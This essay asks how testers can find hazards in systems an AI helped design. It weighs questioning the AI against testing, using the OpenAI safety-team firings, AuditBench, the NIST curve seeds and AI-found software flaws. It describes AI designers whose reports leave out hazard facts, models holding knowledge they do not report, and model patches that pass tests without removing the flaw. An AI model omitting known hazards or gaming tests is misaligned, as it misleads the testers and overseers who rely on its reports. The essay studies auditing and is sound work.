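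The three fired safety team members each explain their dismissal differently, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, through access the company had given her for recruiting and she had asked it to remove. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and warned that the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

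OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed the details or linked the firings to METR. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the three broke the rules or whether the company applied them fairly. A company may have good reason to control what its employees tell an evaluator, as the secrecy over the encryption weaknesses illustrates. Korbak's own account is also consistent with a dispute over how he shared information rather than whether he should have shared it.

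Even so, the dispute could keep facts from testers without anyone deciding to hide them. An engineer who has seen a colleague lose a job, and does not know which conversation caused it, has a reason to answer an evaluator's questions narrowly or ask a lawyer first. According to the letter, this is already happening and current employees are afraid to speak. So far the evidence is mostly the word of three people with a grievance. The dismissals cannot have affected METR's report, which came out about five weeks earlier and praised the researchers for being forthcoming. The next outside investigation at OpenAI would provide better evidence if staff were less willing to talk.

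## Which pattern AI-designed systems would follow, and what each would require

An outside tester can question the people who designed a system, provided they feel free to answer. If an AI did most of the design work, those people may have little to tell, and the tester needs to know whether the missing knowledge is more likely to be in the AI or not to exist at all. There are arguments for both answers and for the view that the question no longer makes sense.

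### The AI as a silo

On one view, accidents would resemble Apollo 13, with the AI in the place of the contractor that had the missing fact.

1. An AI that designs a system will usually have the facts that would reveal its hazards.
2. The AI's reports will often leave those facts out.
3. Testers will therefore miss hazards that the AI could have revealed, and most accidents will come from unknown knowns.

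Part of this argument comes from Christiano and colleagues, but they did not claim that an AI will usually have the missing fact. The full argument combines their work with the research on organizations.

Premise 2 has good support, including the reports to Epoch AI that barely mentioned the lucky training runs. Premise 1 is more doubtful. It is plausible for a pump made of ordinary materials, because the Chemical Safety Board found that most reactive hazards were documented in published literature. A language model's training covers far more of that literature than any engineer could read. Even then, the model might never connect a paper on the polymer with the pump it is designing. Premise 1 is false if the AI is a search program with no literature to draw on.

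### Facts that nobody has

The opposite view is that AI designers will mostly produce hazards that no one knows about.

1. AI-designed systems will often be unlike anything already in service.
2. With an unfamiliar design, both the AI and the testers have to rely on theories and simulations that may be wrong in ways nobody has had a chance to notice.
3. Many hazards will therefore be unknown to everyone, and the accidents will be epistemic.

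Downer holds the general version of this, for innovative technology of any kind. Its application to AI designers is an extension of his work.

The surprising results on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning support premise 2. Premise 1 depends on what people ask for. An AI could propose a thousand unfamiliar valve designs in an afternoon, but a manufacturer could tell it to use only parts with ten years of service. Much software does routine jobs using standard methods, whether a person or an AI writes it.

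The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Some AI-designed systems will have accidents like the Therac-25's, in which the exact fault is new but someone already knows a fact that would justify a precaution.

### Facts a model cannot report

A third argument is that the old categories do not apply to AI models at all.

1. The distinction between known and unknown hazards assumes that anyone who has a fact could state it if asked.
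2. An AI model can use a fact that it cannot report.
3. There is then no right answer to whether anyone knew of the hazard, so the distinction fails.

This too is a construction. Christiano and colleagues' idea of latent knowledge supplies premise 2, but they do not draw the conclusion.

Premise 1 is false. The distinction already covers archives, which cannot answer questions, and a fitter who can tell a bad valve by feel but cannot explain how. Premise 2 goes beyond the evidence, because most experiments show only that a model did not report something, not that it was unable to. In AuditBench, better tools revealed some of what the models had left out of ordinary conversation.

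The argument is still right that a fact nobody can read out of a network's weights is no more useful to testers than a fact nobody has. Testers care who has a fact mainly because that tells them how to get it. For each hazard, it is therefore worth recording both whether anyone had the fact and whether the testers could have extracted it.

### Three ways an AI could design part of a pump

Each argument fits some designs better than others. Suppose that an AI contributes to the hospital pump in one of three ways.

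| What the AI produces | What records exist | Where a missing fact would probably be |
|---|---|---|
| Control software, written by a language model that gives its reasons | The code, the model's comments and its written reasoning | In the model or its records (steps 1 to 4) |
| A neural network that adjusts the dose, with AI agents managing its training | Logs of every training run, but no reason for any single weight | In the logs if it concerns the data or rewards, and often nowhere if it concerns how the network behaves |
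| A valve shape found by a search program | The designs and their scores | Often nowhere (step 5) |

A hazard in the control software might come from an assumption that the flow sensor reports once a second. The model may have written down this assumption while planning and then left it out of its summary. A tester who asked about the sensor, or searched the reasoning for "sensor", would have a good chance of finding the assumption.

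The dosing network is a mixed case. An agent may have noted that the training data contained no patients under 40 kilograms, which would be an unknown known if the testers never saw the note. But perhaps nobody would know what the network would do with a 30-kilogram patient until someone tried it on simulated patients.

The valve comes closest to the epistemic pattern, like Thompson's circuit with its unconnected cells. But the people who wrote the simulation still know what they left out of it, and the tester can ask them. If they held the temperature constant, the tester should start by heating the valve.

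### Matching the remedy to the ignorance

If someone knows of the hazard, that knowledge has to reach the testers. The testers can question the AI, and specific questions about the seal are more promising than asking what might go wrong. They can also search the AI's working records instead of relying on its final report. If several agents did the work, a program can copy all their notes into one place, which helped greatly on HiddenBench.

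These measures don't help if no one knows about the hazard. Testers then need to vary conditions that current theory treats as unimportant. They can also introduce the product slowly. If a hospital starts fifty pumps on the same day, all fifty valves may stick about forty days later. If it starts one pump a week, the first valve sticks when only five other pumps are running, the oldest for 33 days, and the hospital can withdraw those five in time.

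Introducing new pumps slowly would not save the first patient affected by a fault. Protecting that patient requires limiting the damage a fault can do, for instance by adding a device that caps the flow or by using new pumps only where a nurse is close enough to intervene.

Asking and testing can also help each other. If an AI mentions the swelling, the testers know to run the pump for longer than thirty days. But if it wrongly calls the seal safe, they may shorten the trial.

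### A fixed budget and 100 hazards

Testers rarely have the money to both question the AI and test the system thoroughly, so the better use of their budget depends on the share of hazards that the AI knows of. Call that share *s*. If the testers spent their whole budget on asking the AI, they would learn about a share *r* of the hazards it knows of. If they spent it all on tests, they would detect a share *d* of all the hazards. Asking would find a share *s* × *r* of all the hazards, so it would find more than testing whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*r*.

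If *r* is 60% and *d* is 30%, asking is better than testing when the AI knows of more than half the hazards. The testers could also split the budget between the two. Since the easiest questions and most obvious tests come first, suppose that half the money achieves two thirds as much as the whole budget would. Asking would then recover 40% of what the AI knows, and tests would detect 20% of the hazards that remain.

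| Hazards the AI knows of | Found by asking only | Found by testing only | Found by splitting the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 30 | 26 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| 80 | 48 | 30 | 46 |

If the AI knows of only 20 hazards, testers who spend the whole budget on asking it find 18 fewer than they could have. They lose the same number by spending everything on tests when it knows of 80. Splitting the budget finds at most four fewer than the better choice. That small gap depends partly on the assumption about easy questions and obvious tests. If half the money achieved only half as much, splitting would find 20, 28 and 35 hazards, which makes it less attractive but still safer than a wrong guess at either extreme.

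The result also depends on how well asking works. If asking recovered only 35.5% of what the AI knows, the rate for ordinary conversation in AuditBench, the AI would have to know of about 85 of the 100 hazards before asking became better than testing. This is only a rough guide, because AuditBench used planted behaviors, which are not the same as hazards. At a recovery rate of 20%, testing would be better even if the AI knew of every hazard.

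Testers could estimate the share of hazards for which the AI has the relevant fact by checking hazards that earlier tests or accidents revealed. They should leave out hazards discovered by asking the AI, since it necessarily knew of those. If the AI had the fact in 14 of 20 cases, the best estimate would be 70%, but the true share could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. That result would suggest that asking is worthwhile, but wouldn't show that it works better than testing.

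This check is easier with an AI than with people, because a developer can restart a copy saved before the accident, and that copy has no hindsight. A developer who asked it about the pump without hinting at the seal would get a fairer idea of what a tester could have learned at the time than an inquiry gets from witnesses years later.

### How Claude recovered a lost fact

AI can also help people learn things they don't know, including things that somebody once knew. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations on which much of the internet's encryption relies. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the numbers, called seeds, used to generate the curves, but had not explained where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had picked them to plant a secret weakness.

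According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best explanation people had for the seeds was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, made them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, did not remember the details, and nobody could find the archives.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and Claude solved it in under thirty minutes (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that the engineers had started with the time on the computer's clock.

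Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote a program to check it. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) also calculates how much freedom the NSA could have had to cheat. The clock readings date from 1997 and 1998, which together contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could have picked any second and any of the first 16 usable seeds after it, it would have had only about a billion options (2³⁰). The one specific technique that cryptographers had proposed for planting a weakness relied on about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, a small discrepancy that remains unexplained.

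Asking people had failed, and had even misled the searchers, because memories had faded. Claude worked out the method from the published seeds, which still contained enough information to identify it. Halpern and Moses's perfect reasoner would draw such a conclusion automatically.

The problem suited an AI unusually well because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed method reproduces the seeds. But if an AI guessed that a seal would swell after forty days, someone would still have to wait forty days to test the guess.

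### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI is also finding software flaws that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody knew about. Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes by November 10. A year earlier, it averaged about 100 a month (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The company credits AI for the increase. The security firm VulnCheck says researchers found most of the year's new flaws with AI's help (Loupia, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026).

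Attackers may already have known about some of these flaws. But the increase is hard to explain unless AI has made it much easier to work out the consequences of code that developers have had for years.

Finding a flaw doesn't fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and companies access to its models to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says the project had reported 37,966 findings by November 2. Anthropic's public list showed 4,866 flaws that it had reported to the software's maintainers and that still awaited a fix, and 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that the number of findings grew by 11,813 in the eight weeks to November 2, while the number of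 flaws marked as fixed grew by 15.

The main shortage is people to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Maintainers can check reports themselves, but this takes time too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

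These figures probably make the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's list covers only open-source software, so it misses flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the list marks as fixed. Even so, incomplete records are unlikely to explain a backlog of thousands.

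AI might eventually do the repairs as well. In research that began in May 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models rarely succeeded completely. Some of their patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause, so a tester who relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that the flaw was fixed. Because all six flaws were difficult, the results don't show how the models would do on simple ones.

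Even a good fix can help attackers, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what was wrong. Google's researchers told Greig that hackers are getting better at using AI to make this comparison. A hospital that installs updates late may therefore be in more danger after someone discovers a flaw than when nobody knew about it.

In this way, AI searches could reduce the total number of accidents while increasing the proportion that someone could have predicted. If one of the 4,866 unfixed flaws caused a hospital pump to fail next month, investigators would find that an AI had already reported the flaw to a maintainer, who had not yet dealt with it. The hazard would be an "unknown known" for the hospital, although a year earlier probably no one knew about it.
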